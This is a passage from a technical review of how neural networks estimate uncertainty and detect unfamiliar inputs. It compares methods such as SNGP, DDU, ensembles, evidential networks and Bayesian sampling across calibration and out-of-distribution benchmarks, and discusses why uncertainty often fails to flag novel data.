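With knots at 0 and 1 and M = 2, the bound is 0 at the knots, 0.25 halfway between them and 6 at x = 3. The formula makes the bound grow with distance from the data, without sampling. DAREK uses versions of this bound for smoother splines, allows for errors at the knots, and carries the bounds through the network. If a layer's inputs are off by at most 0.1, the layer at most doubles any difference in its inputs, and its own curves are off by at most 0.25, then its output is off by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.45.

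Ataei and colleagues tested the method on tasks that included reconstructing an object's shape from sparse laser scans and steering safely through an unstructured environment. They report that it was faster than Gaussian processes and sampling methods, and that its bounds reliably enclosed the true error. They also report that its uncertainty grew with distance from the data in more regions of the space than the alternatives' uncertainty did.

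The bound depends on an assumption about how sharply the true function can bend. This assumption plays much the same role as the length scale of a Gaussian process, and the bound fails if the function bends more sharply than assumed. The networks are also small, typically with hidden layers of 2 to 20 units, so we can't infer much about large image classifiers from the results.

### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

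For images, the bi-Lipschitz condition can force a network to place two versions of the same pattern further apart than two different digits. In a black-and-white image of 100 pixels, shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel changes every value, so the original and shifted images are √100 = 10 units apart, though most people would call them the same pattern. Turning a 3 into an 8 by filling in four pixels moves the image only √4 = 2 units. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, the features of the two checkerboards must be at least 5 units apart and those of the two digits at most 4.

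Looser constants would let the network arrange images by meaning, but they would also let it place unfamiliar images very close to familiar ones. The condition can't distinguish the two cases because it contains only distances.

Liu and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that the upper bound makes features insensitive to meaningless pixel changes and the lower bound stops the network from ignoring meaningful ones, so together the bounds usually preserve distance in meaning. That would follow if the distance between inputs already reflected meaning, as their definitions assume. With ordinary pixel distance, however, both bounds apply equally to meaningful and meaningless changes of the same size, so any greater sensitivity to meaningful changes has to come from training on the labels.

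Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained DUQ, SNGP and DDU on handwritten digits with different strengths of regularisation and tested them on rotated digits. Strengthening the distance constraint did not clearly improve uncertainty in any of the three. The researchers suspect that pixel distance is the reason. The one method that did improve with stronger regularisation required its hidden features to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, and had no distance constraint.

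Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, do not change how the network is trained. A classifier tends to squeeze the features of each class together in its last layers, while earlier layers may still keep different inputs apart. They measure this squeezing to find an intermediate layer that is both sensitive and smooth, then fit a probabilistic model to its features. They report that this detects unfamiliar inputs as well as or better than single-network methods that modify training. If this result holds widely, spectral normalisation is convenient but not necessary.

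### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Postels and colleagues mainly criticize these scores for being poorly calibrated under shift. Most of the scores are not probabilities, so they could not compare confidence with accuracy. Instead, they measured how reliably a score was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, again as an AUROC. The table covers CIFAR-10 images and street photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, and simulated driving scenes with a changing sun and increasing rain. For the street and driving scenes, each pixel counts as a prediction.

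| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted street scenes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU (density only) | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU did worst by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 and in the simulator. There, a correctly labelled pixel looked more unfamiliar than a wrongly labelled one slightly more often than not. Postels and colleagues single out SNGP as the only single-network method that consistently beat softmax entropy, but in the simulator it was a hair behind. (So was Monte Carlo dropout, by rather more.)

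The result for DDU is less surprising than it looks, because a noisy photograph of a cat may be quite unlike the training photographs and still be easy to recognise. Its low density correctly marks it as unfamiliar but wrongly suggests that the network will misclassify it. DDU also provides softmax entropy for ambiguous inputs, but this test used only the density. On ordinary, unshifted street and household photographs, Mukhoti and colleagues found that density identified misclassified pixels better than ensembles and dropout did. Density predicts errors poorly when many inputs become unfamiliar at once but the network still classifies most of them correctly.

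*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of SNGP, argues that practitioners need both the distance to the training data and the distance to the decision boundary. SNGP's probabilities combine the two, since the mean of the logits reflects distance to the boundary and their variance reflects distance to the data. That probably explains why SNGP held up much better than DDU in the table.

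SNGP's early lead over ensembles has not lasted. Gillis and Trappenberg still describe it as matching a deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues it scored below an ensemble of ten networks on all nine comparisons, for example 0.884 against 0.948 for CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

### Networks that output a distribution over predictions

Evidential deep learning is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty with one network, without measuring distance. The network outputs a number α of at least 1 for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over lists of class probabilities. The "evidence" for a class is α − 1. The predicted probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and the epistemic uncertainty, called vacuity, is the number of classes divided by that sum.

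With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict (0.5, 0.5). The first has a vacuity of 1, meaning total ignorance, and the second has a vacuity of 0.02, as for a coin tossed many times. One pass through one network thus seems to separate ignorance from chance.

Training labels don't show how wide the distribution should be. A common loss is the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. If the α values sum to S, the loss for a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 + 0.5/(S + 1). This loss always falls as S grows, so training favors unlimited evidence even with only one example. To counter this, the standard method adds a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes, and the penalty's coefficient then determines how much evidence is best.

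If an input's label is a fair coin flip and training data is unlimited, no epistemic uncertainty should remain. Yet the loss is lowest at a vacuity of 0.89 with a penalty coefficient of 1, and at 0.04 with a coefficient of 0.01. These values depend on the objective, not on the amount of data. Hofman and colleagues used both coefficients, the larger for CIFAR-10 and the smaller for ImageNet.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made this criticism in a general form in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), and Shen and colleagues took it further in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024).

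Ensembles of linear models ranked inputs usefully even though their scale was wrong, but vacuity may not. The loss includes no unfamiliar inputs, so the evidence for them depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. In the usual version, evidence is the exponential of the network's output, and the outputs of a ReLU network eventually change linearly along a ray. If the largest output is 0.5t at distance t along the ray, the evidence at t = 20 is about 22,000 and the vacuity is about 0.0001. Along a ray where all outputs fall, the vacuity rises toward 1.

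Posterior networks, a later variant, fix the extrapolation by calculating the evidence for a class as the number of its training examples multiplied by the density of the new input's features under that class. An input whose features are far from every class therefore gets almost no evidence. However, the method again depends on the features, so feature collapse would make it fail just as it makes DDU fail.

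Neither version did well in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. On ImageNet, both were among the worst methods at detecting far OOD images and consistently worse than an ordinary network at deciding which predictions to withhold.

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the probabilities over parameters with degrees of possibility. A prediction's possibility is that of the most possible parameter setting that produces it, whereas a Bayesian model averages over all settings. The method still trains one network to output a Dirichlet distribution, but it derives the training target from this possibilistic posterior. The paper reports that the method matches or beats other networks of this kind.

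## How much does uncertainty rise in practice as data move away from the training set?

The claim that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data can mean that it rises on average, that it rises enough to match the increase in errors, or that it is so much higher on unfamiliar inputs that a monitor can identify them individually.

A model's average uncertainty can rise on unfamiliar data without rising enough to match the increase in errors or to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones reliably. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of ordinary photographs, with an average confidence of 90%, and on 60% of blurred photographs, with an average confidence of 80%. Its accuracy has fallen by 30 percentage points, but its confidence has fallen by only 10. Or suppose the uncertainty scores of familiar and unfamiliar photographs follow bell curves of the same width, with the unfamiliar curve half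 a standard deviation higher. With 10,000 photographs of each kind, the difference in averages is unmistakable, but the AUROC for telling the two kinds apart is only 0.64.

### Calibration on corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the foundational test of this question in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each. This gave 80 shifted test sets per dataset, all with known labels. They also tested some of the networks on images from unrelated datasets. They measured total predictive uncertainty, which includes epistemic uncertainty but does not isolate it.

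Their main measure of calibration was the expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. If 600 predictions have a confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time, and 400 have a confidence of 70% and are right 50% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. (A low value does not prove that a model is useful. With ten equally common classes, a model that always gives each class 10% is perfectly calibrated.)

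The table gives the quartiles of this error across the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Mean-field inference, last layer only | 0.058 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.148 |
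| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.053 |

Calibration got worse with stronger corruption for every method, so uncertainty did not rise as much as error. Ensembles performed best. Most of their benefit came from the first five members, although going up to 50 still helped a little. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong corruption, which seems to conflict with the later finding that one much wider network can match an ensemble.

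Good calibration on ordinary test images did not carry over to shifted ones. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the logits by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. Suppose there are two classes and the constant is 2, so a logit gap of 6 becomes 3 and gives a confidence of 95%. If noise reduces the accuracy of predictions with that gap to 70%, their confidence is still 95%, because the same gap always gives the same confidence. An ensemble's average prediction, by contrast, becomes less confident if the noise makes its members disagree.

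The ranking of methods was less tidy outside images. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, the researchers replaced some of the categorical features with random values. The median calibration error was 0.097 for an ordinary network, 0.100 for an ensemble and 0.113 after temperature scaling, so here the correction did harm and the ensemble did not improve calibration. (It did improve the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.385 to 0.366.)

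The scale of the dataset seems to matter too. In 2024, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared 19 methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* by how well each one's uncertainty ranked wrong predictions above right ones. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at the strongest corruption, but for all but one method the ranking stayed almost as good as on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the ranking deteriorated along with the accuracy. They suggest that ImageNet's wide variety of photographs prepares a network for corruption. Calibration was also robust on ImageNet and not on CIFAR-10, but they report that comparison at the weakest corruption strength, where Ovadia and colleagues had found few calibration problems.

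### Foreign data and left-out patients

When an input belongs to none of the model's classes, no label the model can give is correct, so calibration is meaningless and researchers can check only the uncertainty itself. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on pictures of letters from the Not-MNIST dataset. Most methods were confident about the letters. The exception was mean-field variational inference, which did best on MNIST but was hard to train on larger problems.

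When networks were trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic, uncertainty under most methods was highest for sentences from an unrelated collection, lower for posts from unseen newsgroups, and lowest for familiar topics. Only ensembles consistently gave higher uncertainty for the unseen newsgroups than for the familiar ones. In a test on bacterial DNA, the training data covered ten species classes and the test data included 60 more. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

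Results were worse on hospital records. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using 588 features from the first 48 hours of intensive care. To imitate a faulty measurement, they multiplied one random feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the test set. For most models, the AUROC for detecting the corrupted records fell far below 0.5 as the factor grew, because the models became more certain on average as the records became less plausible. This is expected from the theorems on ReLU networks, whose confidence approaches a fixed and usually high level as a feature grows.

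One exception was the anchored ensemble, in which training pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior. According to Young, ensemble members become samples from the posterior under a similar condition. Mean-field inference was another exception, but its uncertainty is of little use because it predicted deaths so poorly (AUROC about 0.62, against 0.85 for most models).

The researchers also left whole groups of patients out of training, such as those with epilepsy or those admitted for elective care such as planned surgery. The uncertainty scores picked out only newborns, whose features differed most from everyone else's. Two simple models of the data's density also failed on these groups, though less badly. For some groups this need not be a fault, since a model may predict the deaths of epileptic patients well without having seen any, but that reasoning does not apply to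 records corrupted by a factor of 10,000.

### When exact Bayesian averaging makes predictions worse

Staying close to random draws from the prior can make a network less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled the posteriors of neural networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow method that comes close to exact inference. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than one trained in the usual way. On the most heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

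Their explanation starts with the corners of MNIST digits, which are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value 0, so its weight is always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect how well the network fits the training data. Because the data provide no information about this weight, its posterior is the same as its prior, and each posterior sample gives it a random value. By contrast, ordinary training pushes this weight to zero because it penalizes large weights.

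Suppose noise raises 100 such pixels to a brightness of 0.5, and the prior on each weight is a standard Gaussian. These pixels add nothing to the input of a hidden unit in the ordinary network, but in a posterior sample they add a random number with standard deviation 0.5 × √100 = 5.

Averaging over many samples does not remove the disturbance, because the network is nonlinear. If a ReLU unit's input would normally be 1 and the disturbance is +5 or −5 with equal probability, the outputs are 6 and 0, and their average is 3. In a linear model, the disturbances would cancel and the average would still be 1, so Bayesian linear regression and Gaussian-process regression do not have this problem.

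Pixels that are always black in training are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. When noise makes the pixels unequal, that undetermined difference affects the output. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same holds for any fixed linear relation among the inputs, and extended the result to the small patches that convolutional networks process.

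The experiments support this account. Along directions in which MNIST images hardly vary, the Bayesian network's sampled weights had almost exactly the prior's distribution, while the ordinary network's weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 least variable directions made the Bayesian network perform worse but barely affected the ordinary one. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 most variable directions. Random noise, which breaks linear relations between pixels, did more damage than rotating or shearing the image, which tends to preserve them.

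Deep ensembles avoid this problem because every member is trained with the usual penalty on weights, which shrinks unused weights toward zero. But the penalty should also remove a warning sign. If all the members ignore the corner pixels, changes there cannot make them disagree, whereas the random weights in the posterior would produce disagreement. Without the penalty, unused weights would keep their random starting values, which make ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The study focuses on accuracy and does not test whether the penalty removes this warning, but it follows from the mechanism.

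Izmailov and colleagues also propose, as a remedy, a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary. With this prior, the Bayesian networks were competitive with ensembles on many kinds of shift, but they were still worse than a single ordinary network on images with altered contrast. The networks had to be small because sampling even these took hours on eight specialised processors.

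### Detection scores in 2026

Hofman and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark measures how well uncertainty separates individual images. The table gives AUROCs averaged over several sets of near and far OOD images.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
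| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

These scores are much better than guessing but not nearly good enough for a monitor. Even with the best method on ImageNet's far images, the familiar photograph gets a higher uncertainty score than the foreign one in about 17 of 100 pairs. On near images, the deep ensemble beat a single ordinary network by only 0.006, and a single network with temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble. DDU, which fits a density to the network's features, was among the better methods on CIFAR-10 but fell far behind the ordinary network on ImageNet's near images. A method's performance on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to its performance on ImageNet,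 as Mucsányi and colleagues had already found on nine of their thirteen tasks.

The credal wrapper also uses an ensemble, but it turns the members' predictions into a credal set, a set of plausible probability distributions. If three networks give a class probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the set allows any probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and a wider range means higher epistemic uncertainty. The wrapper consistently outperforms the plain ensemble, but only by a small margin.

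Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, compute a range for each class probability using only one trained network. They raise and lower the class's logit as far as possible without the fit to the training data dropping below a set fraction of its best value. The permitted change is the same for every input, so a confident prediction gets a narrow range however unfamiliar the input is. For example, if the logit can move by 1 in either direction, a probability of 0.5 gets the range 0.27 to 0.73, and a probability of 0.99 gets 0.973 to 0.996. The paper reports competitive detection of unfamiliar inputs, but in the later benchmark the method scored only 0.644 on ImageNet's near images and 0.678 on the far ones.

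### Which measure separates best?

The 2026 table doesn't show which measure of uncertainty to use, because each method uses the measure from its own paper. Mucsányi and colleagues compared measures more directly. For methods that produce several predictions per image, they tried fourteen ways of turning those predictions into one score, including mutual information, and used each score to tell clean ImageNet photographs from moderately corrupted ones.

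Scores that measure disagreement were often not the best. Among methods that can measure disagreement, the best detector was a shallow ensemble, in which several output layers share one network. When the researchers scored it by mutual information, which measures disagreement, instead of by its best measure, it did no better than an ordinary network. The best method overall measured distance from the training data in the network's features, but the researchers had trained it on corrupted images of exactly the strength used in the test, and it had no advantage at the next strength.

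Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, propose a measure that approximates mutual information. For each class, they divide the variance of its probability across the posterior by twice that probability's mean, then sum over the classes. For the two hypotheses (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each class has mean 0.5 and variance 0.04, so each contributes 0.04 and the total is 0.08, close to the mutual information of 0.082. For (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the total is 0.48, well below the mutual information of 0.637, so the approximation is poor when the hypotheses disagree strongly.

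With this score, one can see which classes cause the uncertainty. Dividing the variance by the mean also lets rare classes contribute substantially. If a class has an average probability of 1%, its variance can't exceed about 0.01, however much the hypotheses disagree, but its contribution to the new score can reach almost 0.5. Toure and Stephens report that the sum gave the highest AUROC in their tests on medical and other images, and that the quality of the posterior approximation mattered at least as much as the choice of measure.

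### Do the estimates keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart?

An alarm based on epistemic uncertainty should not go off for familiar images that are merely ambiguous, so the epistemic estimate must not simply track the aleatoric one. Mucsányi and colleagues found that on ImageNet the two estimates ranked images in nearly the same order for all twelve methods that provide both (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99). On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. They concluded that none of the methods separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

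De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation alone does not show failure. If ambiguous images are also rare in the training set, both kinds of uncertainty are high on the same images, so accurate estimates of them must correlate. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection and put the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement of human labellers. Noise in either measure would lower that figure, so the true correlation may be higher, but it would have to be much higher to explain 0.78.

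De Jong and colleagues propose a different test, which changes one kind of uncertainty at a time. Training on less data should raise only epistemic uncertainty, and swapping labels at random should raise only aleatoric uncertainty. They then correlate each uncertainty estimate with the model's error rate across the training runs. The table shows the size of these correlations for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, with mutual information as the epistemic estimate.

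| What changes | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 0.974 (ideal: 1) | 0.947 (ideal: 0) |
| Share of random labels | 0.015 (ideal: 0) | 0.999 (ideal: 1) |

The epistemic estimate passes the test almost perfectly, but the aleatoric estimate does not, because it also changes with the amount of data. This is more encouraging for novelty detection than the correlations were, since novelty detection uses the epistemic estimate. But the test compares averages over whole datasets, and the researchers acknowledge that success there does not guarantee success on single images. An estimate that passes could still rank two particular photographs in the wrong order.

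The good result also depends on training from scratch. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimates were tiny and the two kinds of uncertainty were almost completely mixed. Copies that start from the same weights are likely to stay similar. Toure and Stephens also found that separation deteriorated with pretrained networks. Pretraining may have hurt the ensemble's results in the 2026 benchmark, where the ImageNet networks started from standard pretrained weights. The problem matters beyond benchmarks because fine-tuning a pretrained network is now the usual way to build a classifier.

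### Errors that every member shares

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, give a more general reason why epistemic estimates rise too little. All members of a deep ensemble are trained on the same data, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much the prediction would change with a different training sample. It also doesn't reflect any error they all share.

The researchers demonstrate both gaps on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the labels have almost no noise, and flattens on the right, where the noise is large. On the left, the networks in an ensemble all smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so they agreed with each other and the epistemic estimate was low. They also missed the data points and learned to treat these errors as noise, which made the aleatoric estimate too high. To measure the full variation, the researchers trained networks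 on 20 new datasets, with ten random starts for each. The ordinary ensemble's estimate was well below that variation.

They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This is sensible for ensembles like theirs, but an estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. In Young's linear example, the ensemble's variance can exceed the exact posterior variance by any factor if the starting scale is large enough.

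## Is high uncertainty the same thing as novelty?

When the members of an ensemble share an error, their disagreement understates the epistemic uncertainty, and a better estimate might correct that. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to using uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs at all. They argue that a classifier's probabilities describe which of its known labels fits an input, not whether the input comes from the training distribution, and that training on only familiar classes doesn't require a network to learn the latter.

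Suppose a network trained to tell cats from dogs learns to use pointed shapes as evidence of a cat. An aeroplane has several pointed shapes, so the network may label it a cat with high confidence, although the two look nothing alike. A monitor that treats low uncertainty as a sign of familiarity would then fail to flag the aeroplane as unfamiliar.

### Ambiguous familiar images and clear-cut foreign ones

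Many ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label because they show several objects, such as a keyboard, a mouse and a screen on a desk. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these images. Networks were much less certain about them than about other familiar images, as they should be. But using uncertainty to distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside ImageNet's thousand, gave an AUROC of only about 0.6.

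Unfamiliar inputs can also fail to raise a network's uncertainty. One network's confidence on pictures of striped patterns from the Textures dataset looked just like its confidence on familiar photographs, and using confidence to detect the unfamiliar pictures was close to guessing.

Li and colleagues then tested 14 networks on three foreign datasets. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of the foreign ones on average. For each of three other scores computed from the logits, the average was also over 60%. On ImageNet-OOD, a standard ResNet-50 accepted 77% of the images, and the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%.

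In a language test, a network classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When given sentence pairs from another dataset, built from image captions, it accepted about 95% of them as familiar, which is no better than guessing. However, these pairs use the same three labels, so low uncertainty on them is a fault only where the network's answers are wrong.

These scores measure the total uncertainty of a single network. In theory, mutual information avoids the problem with ambiguous images, because it is low when all the hypotheses spread their probability over the same valid labels in the same way. The advantage may be small in practice, since Mucsányi and colleagues found that epistemic and aleatoric estimates rank ImageNet photographs in nearly the same order. Mutual information also fails to flag the striped patterns if every hypothesis confidently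 gives them the same label.

### Features that leave out the difference

The same criticism applies to distance between features. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the scaled distance to the nearest class average detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. This overlap is called feature collapse, and it is not a failure at the network's task, which never required distinguishing dogs from cats.

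Li and colleagues tested how much information the features of ImageNet networks contain by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from images labeled as familiar or foreign. Ordinary detectors don't have these labels, yet even the oracle made errors on the harder datasets. The researchers call these errors irreducible. That is a little strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and a different network would have different features.

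Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. Measuring distance only along the directions that best separated a particular foreign dataset raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect Textures and iNaturalist. Choosing the right directions therefore requires a sample of the inputs one hopes to detect.

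*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) measured the same kind of gap between oracles and ordinary detectors on other benchmarks. It also found that one near-OOD benchmark counted a class from the training data as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so a bad score can sometimes result from an error in the benchmark.

### More familiar data, less epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues give a separate argument against treating epistemic uncertainty as a measure of unfamiliarity. As the amount of familiar data grows without limit, the posterior contracts onto a single setting of the parameters, and epistemic uncertainty vanishes on every input, including unfamiliar ones. Low epistemic uncertainty therefore does not show that an input is familiar.

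An experiment with a Bayesian last layer illustrates this. It used features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and a Laplace approximation fitted to a linear layer that sorts aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As training examples were added, the posterior contracted and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, until the Bayesian model did little better than one with a single setting of the weights.

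If the argument is right, Bayesian methods should help most when data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) reports that Bayesian scores beat their single-network counterparts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with at most 5,000 training images. This result fits the prediction, but it doesn't test larger training sets.

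The model determines whether the posterior contracts at inputs away from the data. The table gives the posterior variance for the linear and squared-exponential kernels from the section on exact inference, with noise of variance 0.1 and every observation at x = 1.

| Observations | Either model at x = 1 | Linear model at x = 10 | Squared-exponential model at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 9.1 | 1.00 |
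| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

Familiar data never reduce the squared-exponential model's uncertainty at x = 10, or the uncertainty about Young's hidden bit. Li and colleagues' argument holds if familiar data determine the function everywhere, as they do for a last layer with a fixed number of weights on frozen features. It does not hold for posteriors in general, and nobody has established how closely a full network resembles either case.

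In the linear column, the variance at x = 10 falls but is always 100 times the variance at x = 1, so a detector that ranks inputs by epistemic variance alone would work just as well. The epistemic share of the total uncertainty, however, shrinks. Li and colleagues seem to have scored total confidence, since they compare the result with a model that has no epistemic uncertainty. If so, their experiment provides little evidence about mutual information.

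In the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, a deep ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than a single network even on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images.

### Training on sample outliers

If familiar classes don't teach a network what is foreign, one can add foreign examples to its training. Outlier exposure does this with an extra term in the loss:

*loss = usual loss on familiar examples + α × cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the prediction on an outlier*

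With ten classes, the cross-entropy is 2.30 if the network gives every class equal probability on an outlier, and 6.12 if it gives one class 99% and spreads the rest evenly. Training therefore pushes the network towards uncertain predictions on outliers.

Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a large set of outlier photographs and α = 0.5. Detection improved on most sets of new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look nothing like the outliers. The network also learned to assign high uncertainty to pictures it could otherwise have classified. Accuracy fell on familiar images, and it fell by more than 10% on corrupted or differently sourced pictures of the same ten classes.

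An alternative is to give outliers a class of their own. If familiar and outlying examples are equally common in training, the ideal probability of this "other" class is

*p_out(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))*

where p_in and p_out are the densities of the two kinds of example. This is a real estimate of whether an input is foreign, which the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier is not. But p_out describes only the outliers in the training set. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, since they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

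*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly concludes that detectors trained on labelled outliers tend to do better than others, provided the examples are complete and relevant. This condition is hard to meet for self-driving cars, because the next strange object on the road may not resemble any earlier one.

*Unified Uncertainty Calibration* adds a class without using any outliers. It takes an existing uncertainty score, relabels the 5% of familiar validation images with the highest scores as the extra class, and learns to convert the score into a probability for that class. A high score can then be weighed against a confident label, whereas the usual rule rejects every input whose score is above a fixed threshold. The paper reports better results than that rule on ImageNet benchmarks. The method still relies on the original score, so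 it can't flag an aeroplane whose score is as low as an ordinary cat's.

### Larger pretrained networks

Networks trained on more kinds of images learn more features, and some of these features will separate new classes. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps and recommend it to anyone who must use a classifier to detect new classes. But progress on ImageNet-OOD was very slow. Even for the largest of twelve networks, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best practical detector was consistently worse than the oracle.

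They also compared 54 networks. Detection improved roughly in line with accuracy up to about 75% accuracy, and varied more above that. Some of the best networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the ImageNet-OOD photographs. Their AUROC jumped while their accuracy hardly changed. These networks had already seen the "unfamiliar" classes in pretraining, so the jump isn't evidence that scale teaches a network to recognise novelty. It does suggest a practical benefit, since fewer inputs are new to a network that has seen more.

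### Modelling the density of the inputs

A generative model can estimate p_in(x), the density of familiar inputs, without labels, but a low density isn't enough to show that an input is unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is unfamiliar depend on the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), where p_out(x) is the density of unfamiliar inputs.

A better density model is not necessarily a better detector of foreign inputs. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs are centred at 0 and foreign ones at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model that matches the familiar density exactly gives −2 and 2 the same suspicion score, although foreign inputs are far more common at 2, and its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives higher scores to inputs further right and reaches 0.921, the best possible in this example. If the foreign inputs were centred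 at −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.079.

Density also reflects irrelevant details. Suppose half the images in a collection show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds of each animal equally common. A model that learns the frequency of every breed gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so by this measure every dog looks 100 times as unfamiliar as every cat.

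In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be atypical. Draws from a standard Gaussian with 10,000 dimensions nearly all lie about 100 units from the centre, yet the density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times higher than at that distance. *Machine Learning* (2025) gives this as one reason why normalising flows, generative models that can compute exact densities, sometimes assign a higher likelihood to foreign data than to their own training data. One could instead test whether an input is typical, but the answer depends on which property is measured. The central point is very unusual in its distance from the centre but ordinary in the average of its coordinates.

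The experiments by Li and colleagues bear this out:

- They fitted Gaussians to the features of a ResNet-50, then deliberately made the fit worse by replacing the measured covariance with a trivial one. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily.
- Among normalising flows trained on faces, a higher likelihood on faces did not consistently mean better detection of CIFAR-10 images.
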